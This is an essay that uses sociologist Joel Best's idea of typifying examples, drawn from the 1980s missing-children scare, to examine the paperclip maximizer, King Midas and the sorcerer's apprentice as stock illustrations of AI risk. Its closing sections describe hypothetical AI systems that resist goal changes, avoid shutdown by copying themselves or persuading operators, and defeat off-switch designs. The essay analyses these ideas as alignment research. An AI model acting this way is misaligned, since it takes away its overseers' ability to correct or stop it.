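# The paperclip maximizer, King Midas and the sorcerer's apprentice as typifying examples of AI danger

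## What is a typifying example, and what does it do in an argument about a social problem?

The paperclip maximizer, King Midas and the sorcerer's apprentice are three stories that people tell to explain why advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might be dangerous. The first is a philosopher's thought experiment about a machine, the second is a Greek myth, and the third is a tale about a magician's pupil. None of them describes a real event, but many people have encountered the idea of dangerous AI through one of them, and critics often criticize the stories before addressing the technical arguments.

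In sociology, a *typifying example* is a particular case that a speaker picks to illustrate a social problem and that audiences then take as typical, although it is often more extreme than most cases. The sociologist Joel Best described how such examples work in a study of the American campaign over "missing children" in the 1980s. Researchers eventually counted the children, so we can now compare the campaign's examples with the actual problem.

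### Claims and conditions

Best and Harris (2013) belong to a school called *constructionism*, which studies how people come to see a condition as a problem. In *Making Sense of Social Problems*, they object that the obvious definition of a social problem, a condition that harms a large number of people, still requires somebody to decide how many people make a large number, what counts as harm and how to measure it. For constructionists, a social problem comes into being when someone notices a condition, finds it troubling and tells other people. That person is making a *claim*, a public argument that some condition is a problem and that somebody should do something about it. The person or group making a claim is a *claims-maker*.

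The claims people make about social problems don't always match the harm that exists. Where a man's children count as his property, nobody campaigns against child abuse, however badly the children are treated. In Salem, Massachusetts, in the late seventeenth century, people treated witchcraft as a grave public danger, though nobody there had magical powers.

Constructionists study how people give a condition its meaning, and they set aside the question of whether the harm is real. This doesn't mean they think the problem is imaginary, a reading that Loseke and Best (2015), in *Constructionist Futures*, call a misunderstanding of a research method. Few researchers manage to set the question aside completely. In 1985 Stephen Woolgar and Dorothy Pawluch showed that constructionists kept relying on facts about the conditions they claimed to ignore, and the school divided over how to respond.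 "Strict" constructionists forbid any reference to the real condition. "Contextual" constructionists, a much larger group that includes Best, study the claims but allow themselves to check them against evidence.

In both versions, calling a statement a "claim" does not imply that it is true or false. Someone who warns that AI could kill everyone is a claims-maker, and so is someone who calls the warning science fiction. Either may be right, and we cannot determine which from constructionism alone.

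### The parts of a claim

*Rhetoric in Claims-Making* (Best 1987) analyses the missing-children campaign using the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's division of arguments into grounds, warrants and conclusions. The *grounds* are statements about the facts. In this campaign they were a broad definition of the problem, some horrific examples and some very large estimates. The *warrants* are the values that turn those facts into a reason for acting, in this case the pricelessness and innocence of children and the evils that threatened them. The *conclusions* are the demands for action. A listener can accept one part but not another, for instance agreeing that children are vanishing while doubting that a new law would bring them back.

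Claims-makers usually build the grounds from three parts, which *Defining Social Problems*, a university textbook chapter that draws on Best's later work, lists as a typification, a name and a number. *Typification* means describing a problem as a certain kind of problem, so that people know how to think about all its cases, and a typifying example is the easiest way to do it. The name condenses the description into a phrase that people can repeat. Claims-makers use the number, which is usually large and official-looking, to assure people that the case is one of many.

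An example can change how people understand a statistic. A listener who hears about one murdered child and then hears the figure 50,000 tends to picture 50,000 murdered children, though nobody has claimed that. The political theorist John Dryzek distinguishes examples from the cases that social scientists study: "cases get analyzed, examples get deployed." A speaker chooses an example for its effect on an audience, and that effect has little to do with whether the example is average.

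### Missing children

The phrase "missing children" apparently dates from 1981. Most of the children it covered were runaways. Others had been taken by a parent who didn't have custody. The rarest and worst cases were abductions by strangers.

Muschert, Young-Spillers and Carr (2006), in *“Smart” Policy Decisions to Combat a Social Problem*, recount the events that set off the national alarm about missing children: the disappearance of Etan Patz in 1979, the abduction of Adam Walsh from a department store and his murder in 1981, and a series of child murders in the southern states. Campaigners used these cases to represent the whole problem. Best (1994), in a reprint of *Rhetoric in Claims-Making*, points out that they had a practical reason to do so. The public already felt deeply for parents who had lost a child to a stranger, and an organization such as Child Find could draw on that sympathy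 by tying its cause to theirs. By the mid-1980s, photographs of missing children appeared on milk cartons, grocery bags and billboards, and toy shops and fast-food restaurants were handing out advice on preventing abduction.

Best (1988) notes in *Missing Children, Misleading Statistics* that everyone in the debate agreed that strangers had abducted only a small minority of missing children. Opinion polls found that most of the public believed the opposite. A dreadful example set beside a total that combined all three kinds of case could produce this false belief without any campaigner stating it.

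The numbers proved unreliable when reporters checked them. In 1985 Diana Griego of the Denver Post was assigned a story about a dentist who implanted coded microdots in the teeth of children whose parents feared a kidnapping. According to Time's *Old-Fashioned Pickax Journalism*, Griego called the FBI and several private groups and found nobody who could back up the alarming figures. The newspaper's investigation won a Pulitzer Prize, and the citation in the Pulitzer Prizes' *1986 Pulitzer Prizes* credits it with calming fears that exaggerated statistics had stirred up. Experts told the Los Angeles Times (1985) that about 95% of missing-children reports concerned runaways, most of whom came home within three days. Best (1989), in *Dark Figures and Child Victims*, later examined the official records and found no support for the claims of 50,000 abductions by strangers a year, 40,000 permanently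 missing victims and 5,000 unidentified bodies.

The competing figures for abductions by strangers were these:

| Figure | Whose figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 a year | Campaigners' early estimate, in Best | Abductions by strangers |
| 4,000 to 20,000 a year | National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, revised estimate, in Best | Abductions by strangers |
| Under 600 a year | Child Find, after it gave up the figure of 50,000, in the Los Angeles Times | Abductions by strangers |
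| 200 to 600 a year | Best | Only murders and prolonged absences |
| 142 | National Center, in the Los Angeles Times | Cases with firm records |
| 67 | FBI, for 1984, in the Los Angeles Times | Cases on file |
| 90 to 115 a year | Federal survey of the late 1990s, in Muschert and colleagues | Kidnappings by a stranger or slight acquaintance who keeps the child overnight, takes the child 50 miles or more, demands a ransom, or means to kill or keep the child |

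The estimates differ partly because of exaggeration and partly because they use different definitions. A count that includes brief abductions for sexual assault will be far higher than a count of children whom a stranger killed or kept overnight. This ambiguity persisted after the original campaign. When a New York Times editorial in 2003 put abductions by strangers at about 100 a year, a congressman and the father of a kidnapped girl wrote in to say the true figure was 12,000. Both numbers fit the same federal survey, since the lower one matches its most serious category and the higher one matches all abductions by people outside the family that came to the attention of the police.

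The example also shaped the remedies. Campaigners asked for public awareness, prevention and stronger social control, and much of what they got was protection against predators. Advice about strangers doesn't help a girl whose father has driven her to another state in defiance of a custody order, or a fifteen-year-old who has walked out after an argument. In one broader response, Congress passed an act in 1984 that ordered periodic counts of missing children of every kind. The horror stories therefore helped to bring about the research that later showed how unusual such cases were.

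Muschert and colleagues found the same pattern twenty years later. In June 2002 a kidnapper took Elizabeth Smart from her bedroom in Utah at night. Over the following year the New York Times reported on 22 child abductions, of which between 13 and 16 belonged to the worst category and only one was committed by a family member. The Smart case took up 680 of the 1,045 paragraphs. In the federal survey, by contrast, family members committed about four in five abductions, and about one in a thousand belonged to the worst category. Meanwhile the states were adopting AMBER Alert plans, under which broadcasters and police publicize an abduction at once. The plans are named after Amber Hagerman, whose abduction in 1996 prompted the first one, in the Dallas area. Four states had a plan before 2002, twenty-eight more adopted one that year, and another fourteen did so in 2003.

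Such timing is weak evidence, since states also copy one another. The official explanations are better evidence. Muschert and colleagues looked for the reasoning behind the plans and found that it cited the Hagerman case and the danger from strangers but never mentioned the federal surveys. They conclude that the policy was misguided because it overlooked the most common kind of abduction.

That conclusion goes too far. The Justice Department recommended alerts for children at risk of serious injury or death, and a rare but deadly event may deserve its own system even if there are a thousand milder events for each one. But the figures do show that a system built for the worst cases is a poor response to "missing children" as a whole, which is how the public understood the problem.

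### What an example contributes

A typifying example makes a problem concrete. Most people feel more about a boy who vanished from a department store than about a rate or a category. A concrete example also spreads more easily, because people can retell it without having the evidence at hand.

A typifying example tells people what kind of problem they are facing. Best and Harris give the case of public drunkenness, which a community may regard as a sin, a crime or an illness. The behaviour is the same in each case, but people who see a sin will recommend prayer, those who see a crime will recommend prison, and those who see an illness will recommend treatment. Best (2015), in *Beyond Case Studies*, adds that claims-makers can save a good deal of work by presenting a new condition as a kind of problem that audiences already know. Once people accept that something is a form of discrimination,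 they apply to it everything they believe about the causes and cures of discrimination.

Defining what kind of problem something is also suggests a cause, and usually somebody to blame. A stranger who murders a child is clearly a villain. In a custody battle, either parent may be protecting the child from the other, so the roles are less clear and reporters find the story harder to tell. Once the cause is settled, the remedy follows almost without argument. If predators are the cause, the answer is to warn children and catch predators. In the introduction to a collection of studies on problems from AIDS to drunk driving, Best treats it as a general rule that the way claims-makers typify a problem shapes how the public and policymakers respond to it.

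A typifying example may be unrepresentative, and the same qualities that make it effective make this more likely. Claims-makers pick cases that people will remember, and people remember extreme ones. An extreme case may differ from the rest only in degree, as a fatal car crash differs from a minor one, so that it exaggerates the harm but doesn't misrepresent the cause. The missing-children example was more misleading, because a murder by a stranger has a different cause from a runaway's departure. People who reasoned from the murder were wrong about the mechanism as well as the scale.

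### Examples without events

Claims about dangerous AI have the same structure, but their best-known examples don't describe real events. The people who use these examples made them up or borrowed them from legend, so there is no victim, date or police file. Engineers later recorded real cases of AI systems doing things that nobody wanted.

An AI system is *misaligned* if it pursues something other than what its makers or users intended. A *superintelligence* is an intellect that far outperforms the best humans in practically every field. The central warning is that a misaligned superintelligence could do catastrophic harm and that people might be unable to stop it.

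The paperclip maximizer, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in 2003, is a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as it can. It converts the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclips and factories for making them. Humanity dies out in the process, without any malice on the machine's part.

In the Greek myth, the god Dionysus grants King Midas one wish, and Midas asks that everything he touches turn to gold. Dionysus grants exactly that, so Midas's bread and wine turn to gold too, and he begs the god to take the gift back.

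The sorcerer's apprentice, familiar from Goethe's poem and Disney's film *Fantasia*, is alone in his master's house and enchants a broom to carry water for him. He has forgotten the word that would stop it, so the broom carries water until the house floods. He splits it with an axe, and both halves keep carrying water.

Nobody doubted that Adam Walsh had died. The dispute over missing children was about how many such cases there were, and a reporter could make progress on that by calling people. Everyone agrees that the paperclip maximizer has not happened, so a reporter has no cases to check, and the dispute is about whether anything like it could happen.

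Best discusses the difficulty of making claims about future problems in a chapter of *Bending Opinion* (2011), edited by van Haaften, Jansen and colleagues. People can always ask how anyone could know. Some claims-makers can point to a trend, as climate scientists do with temperature records. Those who predict something without precedent have no trend to extend, which makes their forecasts easier to construct and also easier to dispute. Best mentions "a robot uprising" only in passing, in a list of technological fears that also includes the Y2K computer bug.

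Someone who invents an example can leave out every detail that is irrelevant to the point, which no real case allows, and this may help audiences see the reasoning more clearly. But they can also leave out inconvenient details, and no later survey will expose the omission.

So the questions to ask about Adam Walsh's case need some adjustment before they fit the paperclips, the gold and the broom. Is the story vivid enough that people remember it and pass it on? Is it representative? There is no count of cases to compare it with, so this has to mean that it resembles the failures researchers have reason to expect, in how they come about as well as in how badly they end. Does it convey the right cause, or do listeners blame something else, such as a malicious machine or a careless wish? Does it suggest a remedy that a programmer or a government could carry out?

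## Where did the stock illustrations of AI danger come from?

People who write about AI danger took Midas and the sorcerer's apprentice from much older stories about wishes and magical servants. The mathematician Norbert Wiener was applying such stories to automatic machines by 1960, more than forty years before the first known mention of a paperclip maximizer. Writers on AI usually end the story at the disaster, although in most of the originals somebody then undoes the damage.

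### The old tales and their endings

The best-known version of the Midas story is in the *Metamorphoses*, the long poem of Greek and Roman myths that Ovid finished around 8 AD. Silenus, a companion of the god Bacchus (the Roman name for Dionysus), goes missing and ends up with King Midas, who entertains him for ten days and takes him back to Bacchus. The god offers Midas any reward he likes, and Midas asks that everything he touches turn to gold. Bacchus grants the wish, though he is sorry that Midas hasn't asked for something better. Midas is delighted and tries out his power on a twig, a stone and the doorposts of his palace. But when he sits down to eat, his food turns to gold too, and he admits his fault and begs for help. Bacchus tells him to wash at the source of the river Pactolus, and the power passes from his body into the water, which is how Ovid explains the gold in the soil along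 its banks.

Ovid's Midas recovers completely. More than three centuries earlier, Aristotle alluded in the *Politics* to a harsher version in which Midas starves. The daughter who turns to gold, whom many people remember as part of the myth, comes from Nathaniel Hawthorne's retelling for children in the 1850s. She recovers too, when her father sprinkles her with river water.

The apprentice first appears in *The Lover of Lies*, a dialogue by the second-century satirist Lucian in which a sceptic listens to educated men swap supernatural stories. One of them, Eucrates, says that he once travelled with an Egyptian magician who could dress a broom or a pestle in clothes, say a spell over it and have it fetch water and cook dinner. Eucrates hid in a dark corner and overheard the spell. The next day, while the magician was out, he set a pestle to carrying water, but he had never learned the words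 to make it stop. When he cut it in two with an axe, both halves carried water. The magician came home, turned them back into wood and left Eucrates for good. Lucian presents the story as an example of the nonsense that clever people will believe.

Goethe turned it into a ballad in 1797, in which the apprentice has forgotten the stopping word rather than never learned it. The master returns, orders the broom back into its corner and says that only the old master should summon spirits. Disney's *Fantasia* (1940) cast Mickey Mouse as the apprentice and used music that Paul Dukas had based on Goethe's poem in 1897. Mickey falls asleep while the broom works, dreams that he commands the stars, and wakes in a flood. He chops the broom to splinters, and every splinter grows into a new broom. The sorcerer comes back, parts the waters and swats Mickey with the broom. In every version the master can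 do the same magic safely, so the trouble comes from a beginner using it without supervision.

W. W. Jacobs's short story "The Monkey's Paw" (1902) has no such rescue. An old soldier brings a dried paw back from India. A holy man, wanting to show that those who interfere with fate will regret it, has put a spell on the paw so that three people can each have three wishes. Mr White wishes for £200 to finish paying for his house. The next day a man from the factory where White's son works reports that the machinery has killed the son. The firm accepts no responsibility but offers the parents £200. Some days later White's wife makes him wish their son alive again, and that night something knocks at the door. While she struggles with the bolt, White finds the paw and makes his last wish. The knocking stops and the road outside is empty, but their son is still dead.

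### From magic to machines

In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot" in the early 1920s, the robots rise up and kill almost everyone. Norbert Wiener found the stories of the sorcerer's apprentice and the monkey's paw more useful, because the broom never rebels and the paw grants every wish. He worked in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines, and thought a machine could be dangerous even if it obeyed.

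Wiener's *Science* article *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) disputed a belief he had often met, that machines can produce only what people put into them and that people can therefore step in whenever they like. His counterexample was a checkers program that recorded past games and adjusted the weight it gave to different features of the board. After ten to twenty hours of play, it could beat the person who had written it. Wiener accepted that people could eventually work out how such a machine behaved, but because machines act much faster than people, they might not understand what it had done until long after it had finished the job.

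Wiener explained why this matters by comparing the operator of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia. The patient may have good muscles but gets no information from the limbs about where they are, and so cannot stand. Similarly, the machine's off switch may work, but the operator doesn't find out in time that it needs pressing.

Wiener then brought in the sorcerer's apprentice. In his retelling, the boy is close to drowning when the master reappears. Wiener added that the boy might have drowned if he had needed to search his master's library for the right spell. (In *Fantasia*, Mickey does leaf through a book of spells while floating on it.) Wiener next described a bottle factory whose owner programs it for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt, with a huge stock of unsellable bottles, before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Like the paperclip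 maximizer, the factory makes far too many of a cheap and useful object, but it harms only its owner and has no means of resisting when he shuts it down.

Wiener added that many tales, including the apprentice's, assume that magic is literal-minded. His other examples were "The Monkey's Paw" and the story of the fisherman and the genie from the *Arabian Nights*. The genie story fits poorly because the genie has vowed to kill whoever frees him, so the fisherman's problem is a hostile genie rather than a badly worded wish. Wiener left out the fisherman's escape. The fisherman says he can't believe that such a large genie came out of such a small jar, then puts the lid on when the genie climbs back in to prove it.

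Wiener was concerned with machines that act so fast and so irrevocably that nobody can usefully intervene once they have started. He wrote that people had better make certain they have given such a machine the purpose they really want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". The danger he described requires both a wrong purpose and too little time to intervene. A slow machine with the wrong purpose is only a nuisance, because its owner notices and corrects it, and a fast machine with the right purpose causes no trouble. Wiener used the paw to illustrate the wrong purpose and the broom to illustrate the lack of time.

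The gravest case in the article is about nuclear weapons, not folklore. Wiener thought it quite likely that governments would use learning machines to decide when to launch them. Nobody could train such a machine on real nuclear wars, so its designers would have to use war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win "a nominal victory on points" and sacrifice everything else, including the nation's survival.

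Wiener also compared intelligent machines to slaves. An owner wants a slave to be clever enough to help and also completely obedient, but Wiener thought nobody could have both. The philosopher Laszlo Versenyi took up this paradox in 1974 and argued that to make a clever robot safe, its builders would have to give it all of their purposes for every situation that might arise, which would take almost infinite knowledge.

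Wiener returned to the tales in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), a short book on cybernetics and religion published the year he died. The golem is the clay man whom a rabbi in Prague brought to life in Jewish legend, and Wiener called the machine its modern counterpart. He also explained more fully that magic is literal-minded and gives people what they ask for, whether or not it is what they meant to ask for or should have asked for. Someone who wants £200, but not if his son has to die for it, must say so. Wiener expected learning machines to be just as literal, and he criticized "gadget worshippers" who hand dangerous decisions to a machine partly to avoid responsibility for them.

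Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, made a related complaint in a 1984 afterword to Vernor Vinge's science-fiction novella *True Names*. He wrote that it is always dangerous to give up responsibility for "understanding exactly how our wishes will be realized", and that the more freedom we give a servant to choose the means, the more accidents we should expect. His examples were Faust, the sorcerer's apprentice and the monkey's paw.

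Minsky then raised a difficulty that Wiener's literal-minded magic does not capture, which is that human goals are themselves ambiguous. He thought people deceive themselves when they believe they know what they want and merely have trouble putting it into words. If a genie offered you three wishes, he suggested, you would do well to spend the first on asking "what is it that I want the most". If Minsky was right, a better-worded wish would not have been enough to make Midas safe, because he may have had no clear desire to express.

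Minsky worried most about programs designed to keep making themselves more powerful. He thought a slight accident of design could lead such a program to put its own goals ahead of ours. Here he turned from folklore to science fiction, including Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), in which robots ordered to protect people from harm end up interfering in every part of their lives.

Midas does not appear in Wiener's article or Minsky's list of tales, but he had joined the stock examples by 2014. That year Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, named him alongside the genie and the apprentice in *Of myths and moonshine*, a comment on the website Edge.org (Russell, 2014). Russell was illustrating a formal point, that a system often pushes to extremes whatever its objective leaves out. He drew one moral from all three stories: "you get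 exactly what you ask for, not what you want". This moral suits Midas better than the apprentice, who did want water but couldn't turn the broom off.

Russell later dropped the companions and spoke of "the old King Midas problem", a phrase that Conn (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem*, quotes from him. His proposed solution changes the plot. Instead of giving a robot a fixed objective, its designers should leave it uncertain about what people want and have it learn by watching them. The robot would then treat a request as evidence about a person's wishes and not as the final word. Such a robot, Russell said, would have asked Midas whether he really meant to include his food, drink and relatives, and would have suggested that he point at one object at a time and say a magic word. (The relatives are Hawthorne's addition.)

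The same uncertainty is relevant to the apprentice's problem of stopping the broom. Russell and his colleagues analysed a simple game in which a robot can either announce its plan, giving a person the chance to switch it off, or go straight ahead. They showed that a robot with a fixed objective will go ahead and disable the switch. A robot that is unsure of the objective has a reason to leave the switch alone, because a person reaching for it gives the robot evidence that the plan is bad. In Ovid and Goethe, somebody powerful puts things right afterwards. Russell does not count on such a rescue, so he proposes machines that raise their doubts before they act and allow people to stop them.

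### The paperclips of 2003

The first published description of the paperclip maximizer, which has no source in folklore, is in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003), a six-page conference paper that discusses what goals people should give a superintelligence. Bostrom mentioned paperclips in two sentences, several pages apart, and made a different point in each.

The earlier sentence comes from a list of ways in which superintelligence would differ from other technologies. One difference is that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives, and the paperclip example began as one of two imaginary machines Bostrom used to illustrate this. The first machine's highest goal is to serve humanity, and it has no desire to revolt. The second wants only to make as many paperclips as it can, a goal Bostrom called "completely arbitrary", and it "would resist with all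 its might any attempt to alter this goal". Bostrom observed that humans are rarely willing slaves, but that this need not be true of artificial minds. He did not mention Wiener, but the passage contradicts Wiener's claim that complete intelligence and complete subservience cannot go together.

Later in the paper Bostrom gave a reason why such a machine would resist. A mind with one top goal, X, judges every option by how much X will result, including the option of changing its goal to Y. It would usually produce less X if its goal were Y, so it has a reason to keep the goal it has. Bostrom used the argument to reassure readers that a superintelligence that starts out friendly will not deliberately stop being friendly. But the argument applies equally to a machine whose goal is to make paperclips, so its designers may not be able to correct their mistake once it is powerful.

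Bostrom returned to the paperclips in a section on whether to speed up or delay the development of superintelligence, where he listed ways its creators might fail to make it benevolent. They might build it to serve only themselves, or a well-meaning team might make "a big mistake in designing its goal system", and the machine would transform "first all of earth and then increasing portions of space" into places for making paperclips. A subtler mistake could produce a false utopia, a world that looks desirable to us now but has lost something essential to human life. Bostrom placed his new example in the tradition of the wish stories by closing the paragraph with a warning that we should be careful what we wish for from a superintelligence, because we might get it.

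These two sentences lack much of what people now associate with the paperclip maximizer. Bostrom described no factory owner and no order to make paperclips. He didn't say what the programmers were trying to build or what their mistake was, which left room for a later dispute about the intended lesson. He also didn't mention anyone dying, though a planet made of paperclip factories would have no room for people.

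Bostrom wrote that space allowed him only "a cartoonish sketch of a few selected ideas" in the paper. At the end he argued that superintelligence would probably arrive sooner or later, and that it could protect humanity from other dangers, such as wars fought with advanced nanotechnology. If nanotechnology came first, humanity would have to survive the dangers of both. He concluded that the safest course was to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

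### Who thought of it first?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the organization now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also used paperclips as an example a few months before Bostrom's paper appeared. On 11 March 2003 he wrote to the Extropians list, an email list for people who hoped that technology would free humans from their biological limits. He said hostile AIs would disturb him less if he expected them to have any of the qualities under discussion apart from "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He added that this goal seems stupid to us only because we judge it with our full set of human moral feelings. He didn't explain the example or tell a story about it.

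Bostrom presented his paper at a conference in Baden-Baden that ran from 28 July to 2 August 2003, and the text was on his website by 5 August, so Yudkowsky's post is the earliest known public mention by more than four months. But people normally submit conference papers well in advance, so Bostrom may have written his sentences about paperclips before March. The version on his website is also labelled as slightly revised. The paper cites two of Yudkowsky's works, including *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a long proposal for designing benevolent AI, but credits nobody with the paperclip example.

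Yudkowsky has cautiously claimed the idea as his own. "As far as I know, it's me," he said in a 2018 podcast, transcribed in MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018). He added that people had searched the archives of the mailing list where the idea had plausibly begun and that, if it did begin there, he was the first to say "paperclips". In February 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find the original message, and nobody appears to have claimed the money. He remembered the message as being about an AI that escapes its makers' control and ends up with a goal that tiny paperclip-shaped molecules satisfy most efficiently. The March 2003 post contains nothing about molecules, so either there was an earlier message or Yudkowsky has added details to the surviving one in his memory.

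It is hard to say how much the failure to find that message proves. A forum user who looked into the question with an AI's help reported no mention of paperclips before June 2004 on SL4, another list Yudkowsky wrote for. But Yudkowsky (2004), in *Re: Ethics was In defense of physics*, was already debating them there on 15 February. Since the search missed this post, it could have missed others.

That February exchange shows how quickly people began using the example in arguments. The engineer Keith Henson had objected that a machine might start to think about what paperclips are for, move on to report covers, which hold paper together better, and then give up paper for magnetic media. Yudkowsky replied, "What does it matter so long as there are paperclips?" Henson assumed that the machine would be guided by the purpose paperclips serve for people, but that purpose is irrelevant to Yudkowsky's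 machine because its only goal is paperclips.

*Paperclip maximizer*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, has changed its account of where the idea came from. One version named Bostrom as the first to describe it. A later version traced it to conversations between Bostrom and Yudkowsky around 2003, and the version after that named a post by Yudkowsky to the Extropians list as the source.

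The underlying argument is older than the paperclips, and Bostrom has a better claim to it than Yudkowsky. In an exchange with Yudkowsky (1998), he wrote, "I am not at all certain that being superintelligent implies being moral." He pointed out that some very intelligent people are wicked, and he saw no reason why this should stop being possible above some level of intelligence. At the time, Yudkowsky disagreed. He argued that if something really was the moral thing to do, superintelligent beings would be bound by the same reasoning. When Bostrom said that we would want to make sure the machines were kind to humans, Yudkowsky answered that doing so would be immoral.

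By 2003 Yudkowsky had come to believe that a mind could be superb at reasoning and still devote itself to something worthless. He and Bostrom knew each other's work, so one may have picked up the paperclip example from the other, in conversation or in a message that no longer exists, or they may have chosen it independently. In the surviving documents, Yudkowsky used the word first, but Bostrom published the first account of what a paperclip maximizer would do.

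### Why paperclips?

Neither man explained the choice in 2003, beyond Bostrom's remark that the goal was arbitrary. The usual explanation, from an older version of LessWrong's wiki entry *Paperclip maximizer*, is that the goal makes a good illustration because nobody is likely to give it to a real machine, and because it has little apparent danger or emotional weight, unlike curing cancer or winning wars.

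Paperclips are a useful example because nobody fears them or feels passionately about them. If the example were about winning wars, readers would blame the violence of the goal and assume that peaceful goals were safe. If it were about curing cancer, they would argue about whether the cure was worth the harm. If a machine that only wants paperclips would still destroy the world, the cause must be that a very capable system gives no weight to anything else, rather than malice or ambition. The pointlessness of the goal also makes it harder to believe that the machine knows better than we do, as a listener might suspect of a superintelligence with a more mysterious plan.

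Another advantage of the choice, which the wiki does not mention, is that a count of paperclips has no natural upper limit, so a machine that is to make as many as possible has never made enough. The apprentice's tub is full at some point, and Wiener's factory owner eventually runs out of customers, so in both cases it is easy to say when the work should have stopped.

Other writers have varied the goal to make related points. In an example Yudkowsky published in 2008, an AI set to increase the number of smiles, as a measure of happiness, might fill the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. In their textbook, Russell and Peter Norvig credit Minsky with the idea that a machine asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a long-unproved statement about prime numbers, might turn all available matter into computers to work on it. According to *What's wrong with the paperclips scenario?* by the forum user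 No77e (2023), a blog post by Nate Soares of MIRI inspired Rob Miles's videos about a stamp-collecting machine.

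## What does each story argue, and what does it leave out?

People who tell one of these stories to make a point about AI are making an argument, though they seldom list its premises. The three arguments are quite different. For instance, only the paperclip maximizer involves a machine that makes plans.

### Midas and the missing variable

The argument from Midas is that a wish can ruin the person who makes it even though nothing malfunctions. This can happen when a powerful process carries out the wish exactly as stated, but the person forgot to mention something he cares about, as Midas forgot about eating. AI researchers call this *outer misalignment*, meaning that people have given the system the wrong objective.

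Russell's formal point about the Midas myth is that something left out of an objective tends to disappear altogether. Suppose a machine divides 100 units of land between paperclips, *x*, and something people value, *y*, such as food. If its objective is to maximize *x*, it sets *x* to 100 and *y* to 0, because land used for crops produces no paperclips and crops don't count toward the objective.

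The obvious repair, adding food to the objective, does not make the machine prefer a mixture of food and paperclips, whatever weight food is given. Suppose the machine maximizes *x* + *wy*, where *w* is the weight on food, and the designers set *w* to 0.9. Moving one unit of land from paperclips to food would lose 1 point and gain 0.9, so the machine never does it, and *y* is still 0. The same is true of every weight below 1, even 0.99. With any weight above 1, even 1.01, the machine gives all the land to food and makes no paperclips.

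To get a mixture, the designers need an objective in which food matters more when it is scarce. One such objective is *x* + 5 ln *y*, where ln is the natural logarithm. An extra unit of food is then worth about 5/*y* points. The machine adds food until that value falls to 1, the value of a unit of paperclips. This happens at *y* = 5, and the other 95 units go to paperclips. People get some food, but the amount depends entirely on the number the designers put in front of the logarithm. If people needed 50 units, that number should have been 50. If the machine's land grows from 100 units to 1,000, food stays at 5 and paperclips take 995.

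So the designers have to list everything people value and also get the weights right. The weights then have to stay right as the machine becomes more powerful.

The example assumes that food and paperclips compete for the same land and that the machine controls all of it. An incomplete objective does less damage in a weaker system: if the machine controlled only 10 units, people would keep the other 90 whatever its objective was. Russell allowed for such cases by saying that a system will "often" push the neglected variables to extremes.

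The myth lacks several things that a warning about AI needs. The golden touch is not an agent. It doesn't seek out objects to transform or try to stop Midas from washing it off. He discovers his mistake at his next meal, and the god who granted the wish is willing to cancel it. Nothing in the story suggests that the mistake would be permanent, so a reader could accept all of it and conclude that people should try out their wishes on a small scale first.

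### The broom and the off switch

The apprentice's wish causes less trouble than the process he starts, which has no stopping point and runs without him. The process is harmless at first and becomes a disaster just by continuing. He makes things worse by splitting the broom with an axe, but Goethe's broom isn't defending itself. It doesn't dodge the axe, and the halves keep working only because the spell still acts on them. The tale would suit a warning about any runaway machinery, intelligent or not.

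Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, turned the broom into an agent. In this version, first given as a talk at Google, Mickey Mouse writes a computer program instead of casting a spell. The program contains a scoring rule, which we can take to be 1 point if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't. The broom predicts the score each available action would lead to and picks one with a high expected score.

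The rule has the same problem as Midas's wish, because it omits everything else Mickey cares about, such as a dry floor. A less obvious fault is that it gives the broom a reason to keep adding water, even though the goal is only to fill one cauldron and extra water earns no extra points. The broom can never be quite certain that the cauldron is full. If it puts the probability at 99.9% and has buckets to spare, it will use them to raise the probability a little, in case there is a leak or "full" means slightly above the brim.

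The same reasoning applies to the common suggestion of making the paperclip maximizer safer by asking it for a fixed number of paperclips. Suppose the machine scores 1 if at least 1,000 paperclips exist and 0 otherwise, so its expected score is the probability that it has succeeded. It makes 1,000, counts them, and puts that probability at 0.99. Building a better counting device would raise it to 0.999. If nothing else affects the score, the machine builds the device, however much that harms anyone else. A third check might add another 0.0009, so the machine carries that out too. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) describes a machine of this kind that has to make 32 paperclips and tests them indefinitely, acquiring more resources to do so.

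Much depends on the condition that nothing else affects the score. Bostrom also states this condition when he says that the extra tests must have no relevant downside for the machine. If the designers deduct 0.01 points for each new device, a device that adds only 0.009 is no longer worth building, and the machine stops. They could also tell it to accept any plan with at least a 0.99 chance of success, but a plan to cover the planet in counting devices would also pass. Soares treats this as a set of research problems, including how to make a system not try too hard and how to make it avoid large side effects. A modest target can therefore help if it comes with the right penalty, but it is hard to define a penalty that covers kinds of damage nobody has thought of.

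A broom that acts on predictions also has a reason to avoid the axe. Suppose it predicts that the cauldron will be filled with probability 0.99 if it keeps running and 0.2 if Mickey switches it off now. Being switched off would lower its expected score by 0.79, so a sufficiently capable broom would look for ways to prevent this, for example by copying itself elsewhere or convincing Mickey that it is safe. It would not need to fear death or want to rebel to do this. In an example that Soares takes from Russell, a robot on its way to buy milk chooses the safer road because it can't bring back any milk if it is wrecked.

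Adding an off switch to the scoring rule is surprisingly hard. Mickey could award points for filling the cauldron while the button is up and for idling once someone presses it. But if idling is the easier way to score, the broom has a reason to get the button pressed, and if filling the cauldron is easier, it has a reason to keep people away from the button. Mickey could remove both incentives by making the two states equally valuable. The broom would then behave as if nobody will ever press the button. It wouldn't tamper with the button, but it would approve an update that deletes the code connecting the button to anything. In 2017 Soares knew of no design that let people use the button, gave the system no reason to influence them, and gave it a reason to keep the button working.

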